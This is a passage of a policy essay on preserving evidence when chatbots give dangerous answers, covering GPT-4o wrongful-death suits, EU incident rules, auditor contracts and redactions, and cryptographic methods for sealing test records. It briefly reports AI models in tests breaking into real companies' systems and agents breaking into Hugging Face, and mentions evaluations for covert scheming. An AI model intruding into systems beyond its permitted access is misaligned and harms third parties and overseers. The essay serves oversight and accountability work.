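This ruling lets lawyers investigate without giving their opponents a record of every failed attempt. But the other side then doesn't learn the total number of trials, which it needs to judge how often the behaviour occurs. If the model is still available, the developer can estimate the rate by running its own tests. If the developer has replaced the model and kept no copy, neither side can estimate it. A plaintiff who wants to prove a failure rate would do better to have an expert witness design the trials, report all of them and defend the method in court. The dosing tester is not anyone's lawyer, so they should expect to disclose the 170 safe answers along with the 30 dangerous ones.

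### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

No publicly known court order has required an AI developer to keep a particular model version or its weights. The lawsuits over deaths attributed to GPT-4o are the obvious place to look for one. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and more families sued later. An order could exist under seal, or the parties could have agreed privately to keep the model, so the absence of a public order does not show that OpenAI has deleted anything.

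One such case is *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, which Tech Justice Law filed in San Francisco in June 2026. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o. Her mother alleges that when Carrier mentioned suicide in early 2024, ChatGPT encouraged her to contact a helpline and people she trusted. The complaint alleges that repeated updates then made the model more flattering and more likely to encourage emotional dependence, and that its replies had become dangerous by the summer of 2025.

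The family has transcripts, so the main dispute may be over why the chatbot wrote what it did, which is harder to establish. To find out whether the updates changed the replies, an expert would want to run the same conversations on the versions from before and after each update. Carrier's own messages also changed during those eighteen months, and without the old versions it would be hard to separate their effect from that of the updates. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the expert would probably need the company's stored copies.

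The complaint does not ask OpenAI to preserve those versions. It asks the court, among other things, to order the deletion of models built from conversations with Carrier and other vulnerable users. A family might reasonably want that, and a court would ordinarily order deletion only at the end of a case, when this plaintiff no longer needed the evidence, but other families might still need it. A judge who orders deletion could first require that a sealed copy be kept for pending cases and not used in products or further training.

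OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that it does not expect more litigation. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases that month, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. If old versions of GPT-4o are relevant to any of the suits about the model, OpenAI probably already has a duty to preserve them. But the federal sanctions in Rule 37(e) do not govern cases in California's state courts, which have their own rules on lost evidence. A specific preservation order would remove much of the uncertainty about what OpenAI must keep.

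### What the EU requires after a serious incident

Official investigators often need evidence before anyone has sued. In the United States, a company commits a crime if it destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, but an engineer who patches a chatbot to protect users normally has no such intent. The European Union's AI Act has a more specific rule about changes to an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

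After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that involves "altering the AI system concerned" in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It does not need their permission, so it could notify them and change the system the same day. Article 73 also does not require it to save the old version.

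The wording leaves a more serious gap. The prohibition applies to investigations that alter the system, but the same paragraph requires corrective action without delay. A provider could argue that an emergency patch is a correction and not an investigation. It could also argue that the restriction begins only after it reports the incident, by which time it may have had up to 15 days to make changes. An authority would probably reject both arguments as contrary to the rule's purpose, but clearer drafting would have prevented them.

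The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, and the Commission released a draft for consultation that September. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73(6) will have little practical effect.

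Even then it may not cover the dosing chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk just because people ask it about medicine. If a company sells the chatbot as a medical device, it may well be high-risk, but Article 73 limits incident reports for such devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so a poisoning would go through the EU's separate reporting system for medical devices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own incident-reporting duty under Article 55 of the Act, but that article has no equivalent restriction on altering the model.

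### The rule for aircraft wreckage

Aviation law deals more directly with the conflict between protecting people and preserving evidence. The US rule *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, in the eCFR, makes the operator responsible for preserving the wreckage and records after an accident that requires official notice, until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody or releases them. Before then, people may move the wreckage only as needed to remove anyone injured or trapped, protect the wreckage from further damage, or protect the public from injury. If possible, they must first make sketches, notes and photographs of its original position.

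A similar rule for hosted models would let the developer act immediately to protect users, as long as it saved the old configuration first. This should be easier than preserving wreckage, because a developer can copy a system prompt or classifier exactly, whereas a photograph of a broken wing loses most of the detail in the metal.

The aviation rule also takes effect when an accident happens, whether or not anyone threatens to sue. AI regulators would have to choose their trigger carefully, because aircraft accidents are rare and obvious, whereas a popular chatbot may receive thousands of complaints a week, many of them mistaken. Requiring developers to keep a full copy of the system after every complaint would be excessive, but it seems reasonable after a death or serious injury that the system may plausibly have caused. For other complaints, the developer could keep a short log of changes.

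### When a litigant knows that others are in danger

A patient's lawyer may have good reasons to advise saying nothing to the developer until the complaint is ready. The lawyer owes loyalty to the client, not to other users, and American law generally doesn't require strangers to warn people of danger. An early letter also gives the developer time to prepare its defence, and a successful lawsuit might do more for safety in the long run than one silent patch.

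The harm to other patients could be large, though. Using the invented figures from earlier, the chatbot gives 150 dangerous answers a day, or 18,000 over the four months a lawyer might take to prepare a case. A letter sent on the first day would prevent about 15,000 of them if it led within a week to a repair that removed 90 percent of the failures. Most recipients might never have acted on those answers, but if even a very small fraction did, there could be several poisonings.

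Evidence can also be lost if the patient stays silent. The developer may replace the model at any time for unrelated reasons, and if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit, it breaches no duty by doing so. A preservation letter reduces that risk, so it is usually also in the patient's own interest to send one early, once the patient has exported the conversations and saved whatever else is within reach. Saving this material should take only days.

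A dishonest company might respond to the letter by destroying what it had, and the patient could have trouble proving it. If the lawyer has specific evidence that the developer has done this before, the lawyer could prepare a short complaint and ask a court for an urgent order the same day the developer receives the warning. Courts sometimes act quickly. In a suit alleging that GPT-4o had fed a stalker's delusions, a San Francisco judge ordered that his ChatGPT account stay blocked. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* quotes a statement that this took the judge less than one business day. Blocking one account is much simpler than preserving a model, but the case suggests that a litigant in an emergency need not wait for a perfect complaint.

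If the client insists on silence, the American Bar Association's model rules still permit, but do not require, the lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. California's exception is narrower and concerns criminal acts, so a lawyer would have to check the state's rule before warning anyone against the client's wishes.

Whether a litigant should warn the developer before filing depends largely on what the litigant knows. A bereaved parent who finds one alarming conversation on a child's phone may not know whether the chatbot treats other people the same way, and has no obligation to run 200 trials to find out. Another private warning may also add little if the developer already knows about the flaw from earlier lawsuits. But a litigant should not stay silent until filing if their expert has found that the chatbot regularly recommends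 dangerous doses and they have no reason to think the developer knows. The expert can save the results that evening, and the lawyer can send the warning and the preservation demand the next morning.

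## Auditors and evaluators who work under agreement with developers

Unlike litigants, auditors who work under an agreement usually can't choose when to warn the developer, because the developer gives them access, knows what they are testing and normally sees their findings first. The open questions are who can delay, cut or block the published report, and whether the report records which version the auditor tested.

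Auditors who work under agreement with a developer may see unreleased models, training records and other material that outsiders cannot. But an auditor who publishes against the developer's wishes risks being sued and losing future access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

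### Comments, delays, redactions and vetoes

Suppose the developer of the dosing chatbot invites an auditor to test it, and the auditor also gets 30 dangerous answers in 200 trials. The contract might give the developer any of the following powers over the report.

| Term | What the developer can do | Fair use | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Point out factual errors before publication | Showing that the auditor misgraded two safe answers | Arguing over wording until the auditor calls the flaw "occasional" |
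| Security delay | Postpone publication while it fixes a flaw | Blocking a jailbreak before its text appears | Asking for more time after each partial fix |
| Redaction right | Remove certain kinds of information | Removing a working attack or a patient's details | Removing the failure count as "commercially sensitive" |
| Veto | Stop publication altogether | Holding back a report that would be dangerous even in summary | Burying a report because it is embarrassing |

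A comment period does the least harm because the auditor still decides what to write. It can still erase a record if the developer corrects its claims in response and the auditor publishes only a review of the corrected version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, avoided this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote an updated review, published it alongside the original review and recommended that readers use the original.

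A security delay, like an embargo, needs an end date, because a developer that can keep renewing the delay can in practice veto publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions.

Redactions can be harmless. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redacted material: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of it had affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to take METR's word for that, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

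OpenAI's contracts at that time let it veto publication. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from them, one of which requires OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure". OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular had all published work after such reviews. There is no public evidence that OpenAI blocked a critical report, but outsiders would have trouble finding any because contract terms were confidential too.

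The same excerpt treats the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, including unreleased "versions and snapshots". If the dosing auditor finds the 30 bad answers in an early version and the developer releases only a corrected one, the auditor needs permission to reveal that the early version failed. In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets, but by then the released model may have been retired as well.

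### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators' terms improved in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

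According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides which passages fall into them. In the dosing case, a category such as "unreleased product performance" could cover the entire result if the developer interpreted it broadly.

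The first major report under close access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. It describes Anthropic's broad right to redact "any non-public information". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

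Those redactions had a broad effect, even if each one had a good reason. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose little by relying on a competent evaluator's summary when the evidence clearly points one way, but if specialists could reasonably disagree about it, other specialists need to see it. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had similarly argued that because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, the field can't develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment".

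Anthropic counters that some relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it is better to show it to evaluators than to nobody. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example that supports this. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as large but less than double. In the private version, the company thought it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An evaluator who saw only the public report could not have noticed the difference between the two versions.

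A more basic objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank cannot lawfully dismiss its examiner for writing a critical report. The comparison would fit better if governments gave AI evaluators a legal right of access. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

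### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes details of all four arrangements.

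| Assessor | Work | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months testing whether models covertly work against their developers | Two public reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the access that OpenAI agrees to |
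| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI sees the report early; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some lessons |

Apollo Research also agreed not to publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an engineer's careless remark from appearing as a fact about the company. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true and damaging, although Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how that limits its conclusions.

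Apollo Research calls this right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It is probably the most useful protection in these agreements. If the dosing auditor could write "the developer removed our failure count", readers would at least know to distrust a reassuring summary. They would not know this if the developer removed the count silently, and if the developer vetoed the report, they would not know that there had been an audit. But the notice doesn't tell readers the count, and a developer that doesn't mind looking secretive can still withhold it.

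Transluce will similarly report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a body with authority over the company will see the redacted parts. Transluce can appeal redactions to that committee after trying its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives. This is better than no appeal, but it isn't independent arbitration, because every stage takes place within OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

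Critics have complained more about access than about publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to speak with employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

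The terms matter because more developers will soon sign such agreements. Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company could meet that deadline by hiring an auditor who has no right to publish anything.

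### AEF-1 and a proposal for frontier audits

A developer can turn down an auditor who negotiates alone and choose a competing auditor who accepts worse terms. A shared minimum standard would make that harder. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for independent evaluators, publishes one called AEF-1. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe AEF-1 as a set of "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to carry out the intended assessment. They add that it does not specify which kind of access each case requires.

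Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 concerns evaluators' disclosure policies. Once a policy is public, readers can check whether the evaluator followed it, and a developer knows before signing whether the evaluator normally gives notice. But the contract may override the policy, as Transluce acknowledges in an exception to its own. If the dosing auditor's policy promises publication within 60 days but the contract gives the developer a veto, the developer can still block publication. The auditor therefore needs to disclose the contract terms as well, and Transluce plans to do this for its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1.

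Brundage and colleagues went further in January 2026, proposing "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts with secure access to non-public information would check developers' safety claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. The proposal defines four assurance levels by how much an audit can establish. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. An auditor at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

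The proposal's publication rules would give companies structured opportunities to point out factual errors, but not to influence conclusions. The public might receive a summary or redacted version, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. The proposal also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

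Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from a larger market for audits. The burdens it would impose therefore deserve careful scrutiny, but these organisations also have direct experience of what goes wrong. The recommendation that a finding should state the conditions under which it remains valid seems the most useful for the dosing case, and it would require very little extra work from an auditor.

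### Private notice in practice

Government testers offer evidence that private notice can work well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025, describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In July the American team worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two vulnerabilities. It reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British team began testing in May and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to fixes in products, policy enforcement and classifiers. The agencies also reported weaknesses to Anthropic that year, and the company fixed them before publication.

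Telling the developer first was right, because users got the fixes quickly and attackers got no instructions. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to choose a successful example, and it gives outsiders no way to check how completely the fixes worked.

Giving developers notice worked less well in 2026 for Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. In May, models it was testing broke into real companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in late July. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August and said that two outside testing partners had identified incidents. The other companies disclosed separately. Google was the last, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

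Irregular then said publicly that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue. OpenAI attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, saying that the test systems had live internet access although the models' instructions described a simulation. Constantin points out that four companies each losing control of a model would suggest a problem with the models, while one misconfigured test environment suggests a problem with a supplier. The public had to piece this together over seven weeks, although The Next Web had linked three of the companies to a single supplier in August.

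Each developer could describe its own incident accurately and still mislead readers about the incidents as a whole. Irregular was best placed to correct that, but its own setup was part of the problem, and it may have owed each client confidentiality. A contract for testing several developers' models should therefore let the tester announce a shared cause by a fixed date, even if it cannot name its clients. A notice in mid-August that one test environment had affected four developers would have revealed almost nothing useful to an attacker.

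### When the tested version has not been released

Notifying the developer of a flaw seems harmless if an auditor finds it before a chatbot is released. No patient has received a dangerous dose because of the flaw, and the developer can fix it before anyone does. Delaying publication harms the public much less than it would for a live product, and the auditor has a strong reason to report the flaw at once.

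However, an unreleased model may already be in use inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise there, long before release. It also argues that tests of the final version could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The flaw may also exist in an older model that the public is still using. If the dosing auditor finds 30 bad answers in the new version, the auditor should report them and then run the same questions on the current one. If the current model has the same flaw, a delay could put patients at risk, even if it would be harmless for the new model.

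Fixes made during an audit create another problem because evaluators often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators may also receive several versions of a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

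Suppose the auditor runs 200 trials on an early version of the chatbot and gets 30 bad answers. The developer retrains it, and the auditor has time for only 50 trials on the launch candidate, which gives safe answers in all of them. If the failure rate were still 15 percent, the chance of 50 safe answers would be 0.85^50, or about 3 in 10,000, so the model has almost certainly improved on these questions. But 50 safe answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. A report that gave only the combined failure rate of 12 percent (30 in 250) would not accurately describe either version.

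The auditor should publish both results with their version identifiers. The later result is the better guide for patients, but the early one shows that the developer either missed a serious flaw in its own tests or had not yet fixed it. If the contract forbids any mention of unreleased versions, the report can include only the 50 safe answers, and readers will think much better of the developer's process than the auditor does.

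### When the model changes after the report

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when important assumptions no longer hold, new reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour. An auditor of the dosing chatbot could state that the result holds for one snapshot and one set of classifier settings, and that any change to either requires a new test.

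This works only if the developer tells the auditor about changes. The auditor could detect some changes by running a small set of dosing questions every week, but a contract that required notice of each change would be cheaper and more reliable. It would also address the gap between the models described in safety reports and the models customers use, which none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard had closed.

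Evaluators have begun to date their findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the "July 15th models". METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Newer models cannot make that finding false, because it concerns the models that existed in July.

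A date alone may not identify the system. When a reader of METR's GPT-5 evaluation asked which model METR had tested, Sato answered that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have included this. OpenAI has pointed out that an AI agent's performance also depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. An auditor who tested the dosing chatbot with a search tool should record the tool, since the same model might give worse advice without it.

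Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to the same model important for independent replication, even after the developer releases an update. They add that such access makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs. An auditor is better placed than most outsiders to get this access, because an auditor can ask for it before signing the contract, when the developer still wants the audit.

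If the developer refuses, the report still has some value as a historical record. It can show that a named version gave 30 dangerous answers on certain dates and that the developer knew. It can also provide evidence about the company's safety process, which probably changes more slowly than its models. But a patient choosing a chatbot six months later needs a test of the current version.

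## Ways to warn a developer and keep the record

An auditor can negotiate for continued access before signing a contract. Most people who find a flaw have no contract, so they need to collect their evidence before the developer learns what to fix. They can do much of this alone in a day or less. The rest requires help from the developer or from someone both sides trust.

### Capture before notice

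A sceptic will want to know how the dosing tester got the 200 saved answers. For each trial, the tester should save the exact question, any earlier messages, the whole reply, the time, the account type and the settings. If the trial used an API, the tester should also keep the version name and the request ID, which the developer can use to find the same exchange in its own logs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that the reporter's location matters too, because laws differ from place to place.

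A chat app gives the tester less to save. A screen recording is harder to fake than a screenshot, and an export of the account's data adds a second copy. Many apps can also create a public link to a conversation, which is fairly convincing because the page is on the developer's website. But the developer can remove the page, and it may not show instructions that the user saved elsewhere in the app.

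Testing only the API would be a mistake, because it can miss changes on the website. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeated runs of a prompt that asked xAI's Grok 4 to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025 the scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The API average was 24.8 both times. A single run on the website in the first round could have given almost any score.

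An independent witness makes the record much stronger. The witness picks questions at random from the tester's list and runs them from a separate account before the developer hears about the flaw. If the model fails on 15 percent of the questions, a sample of twenty will almost always produce at least one dangerous answer. A doubter would then have to believe that both the tester and the witness invented their results. But the witness does not show that the questions were fair, because the tester wrote the list.

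Witnessing takes an hour or two. Each extra person who sees a dangerous jailbreak adds to the risk of a leak, so the witness should have experience handling such material. Anthropic already pays for a similar check on the software bugs its models find. By 2 November 2026, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent of them, according to Anthropic (2026). The company also sends many findings to software maintainers without this check, and warns that those may include false positives.

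### A sealed record

The tester can prove that a file existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. For the dosing record, this takes four steps:

1. The tester puts the questions, answers, times, grading rules and their own name into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. A free program computes the file's hash, which would be completely different if even one dose in the file changed.
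3. The tester sends only the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it.
4. After the fix, the tester publishes the file and the signed timestamp. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. Teaching notes from MIT compare it to a digital lock-box. Nobody can see inside until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot swap the contents.

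The random number prevents guessing. *Komitments*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, gives the example of a man who wants to prove later that he knew "Konrad is an enemy agent". If he publishes the hash of that sentence alone, someone who suspects Konrad can hash the same words and see that they match. If he hashes the sentence together with a 128-bit random number, a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need around ten billion billion years to try every possible number. The random number matters more for a one-line claim about a chatbot than for a file of 200 long answers, which would be hard to guess anyway.

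The timestamping service learns nothing about the flaw. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies that the service receives only the hash and may not examine it beyond checking its length. The service also leaves the requester's identity out of the timestamp, so the tester's name belongs inside the file. Emailing the hash to several people with no stake is a less formal way to get much the same result.

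Anthropic uses commitments for security flaws in other people's software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues gave hashes of documents about unpatched vulnerabilities and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 such hashes by November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers details such as the flaw's description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. After the disclosure period, readers can download the original text and check it against the hash.

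A commitment proves when the file existed, but not that the model produced its contents. Carlini and colleagues note that their files "could be empty" for all a reader can tell before the reveal. The tester could have typed all 30 dangerous answers by hand. But the commitment does rule out the tester rewriting the record after seeing the fix or the developer's reply. If the developer's logs later match the file, the two sides have little left to dispute.

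A dishonest tester could also commit to ten contradictory files and reveal only the one that proved correct. A public list of every commitment makes this harder. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, even when it withdraws the finding, so readers can see how many claims it abandoned. The ledger's dates are less reliable, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. A timestamp from an outside service avoids this problem.

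Timestamps can become less reliable with age. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. If a court might examine the record in ten years, it would be sensible to choose a timestamping service that signs with one of those standards, or to get a second timestamp before the first becomes doubtful.

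### Proof that the developer's system wrote the answers

A saved web session does not prove where an answer came from. Secure websites use an encryption protocol called TLS, which attaches a checksum to each message. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the user's computer holds the same secret key as the server, so a user could change "5 ml" to "50 ml" in the answer and compute a new checksum that looks valid.

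The simplest remedy is for the developer to sign each answer. Yongjie Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to do this with existing APIs without changing their normal replies. The tester's software sends a question and asks for an attestation. The server hashes the question and the answer, signs the pair and returns the signature with the answer. If the tester later altered either one, the signature would no longer match. The tester can also mark the attestation as required, and a server that can't provide it should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

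With 200 signed answers, the tester could show that every one came from the developer's service, so the developer could not dismiss them as fakes. But the signatures would not identify the weights or rule out a hidden system prompt, so they would not show which version was at fault. They also would not reveal any trials the tester left out.

The developer would pay for signing, which should be cheap. It would have a reason to object, though, since it could no longer cast doubt on an embarrassing answer. Signing also raises a privacy concern, because someone who obtains the signature for a short, common question may be able to guess the question. Guan recommends adding a random value to prevent this. The system is still a prototype, which Guan has tested on simulated services.

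A user can notarise a web session without the developer's help. The user and an independent notary set up the connection to the developer's server together, and each holds only part of the secret key. Only the user can read the conversation, but the user cannot forge an answer without the notary's help. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the record. The user can later reveal the question and answer while hiding private details such as a password.

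*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this on APIs for Claude, GPT-4o and two Mistral models. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.8. The 32nd message of a conversation took 6.6 seconds, because each request resent the earlier messages. The tester could mostly avoid this slowdown by starting a new conversation for each dosing question. The public notary the researchers used allowed only 4 kilobytes of outgoing and 16 kilobytes of incoming data per session. That is enough for a question about ibuprofen, but not for the months of conversation at issue in some of the GPT-4o lawsuits.

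The method also uses a lot of data. TLSNotary estimates that an upgraded version would need to upload about 35 megabytes for a session with a 1-kilobyte question, so 200 separate sessions would need about 7 gigabytes. The tester could instead notarise a random sample of 40 trials, and would expect about six dangerous answers among them. The tester can't notarise only the dangerous answers, because the notary has to take part before anyone knows the answer.

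Notarised sessions are not yet a dependable way to keep evidence. Readers have to trust that the notary did not help the tester cheat, though Grigor and colleagues point out that several notaries could share the role. The software also supports only TLS 1.2. An earlier edition stopped working when websites moved to that version, according to TLSNotary (2025), and the same could happen as they move to 1.3. The developers' roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a production-ready release as planned for the second half of 2026. For now, a tester with the technical skill might notarise a sample to supplement ordinary records.

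### A copy for a neutral coordinator

The tester can send the report simultaneously to the developer and to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator's copy shows what the developer received and when, and neither the tester nor the developer can alter that copy. It does not show that the report is correct unless the coordinator repeats the tests.

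A coordinator can also save the finder work when several companies share a flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks finders to submit a separate report to each affected organisation. The reporting tool FLARE-AI can send one report to all of them and to a coordinator.

The coordinator's staff do most of the work. The main security objection is that another organisation holds the details of an unrepaired flaw. For a dangerous jailbreak, the finder could give the coordinator a general description and the hash, and send the text only to developers who need it.

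CERT/CC already does this work for security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts reports about any organisation's systems, allows anonymity and asks for at least 13 fields. The dosing flaw has no attacker, so it probably falls outside CERT/CC's scope. The AI Incident Database would be a better fit because it also accepts hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, but it does not coordinate with developers, so the tester would still have to contact the company. No well-established body both coordinates repairs and keeps evidence for behavioural flaws. Creating one would probably help more than improving the existing forms.

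### Questions the developer does not receive

A tester can run a second set of questions before reporting a flaw, withhold it from the developer, and rerun it after the fix to see whether the fix covers more than the reported examples. If the model failed on the withheld questions 16 percent of the time before the fix and 9 percent afterwards, the fix eliminated less than half of those failures.

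The tester should include the second set of questions in the sealed file. Otherwise the developer could suspect that the tester wrote unusually hard questions after seeing the fix. Sealing the questions beforehand rules that out, but they can still be unrepresentative of what patients ask.

It is hard to withhold questions from a developer whose model has already answered them, because the developer's logs contain every question. The developer could find the second set by looking up the tester's account. A witness could run these questions from another account, if the terms of service allow it. Even then, a second set is fully useful for only one retest, because a developer that finds the retest in its logs can tune the next fix to those questions.

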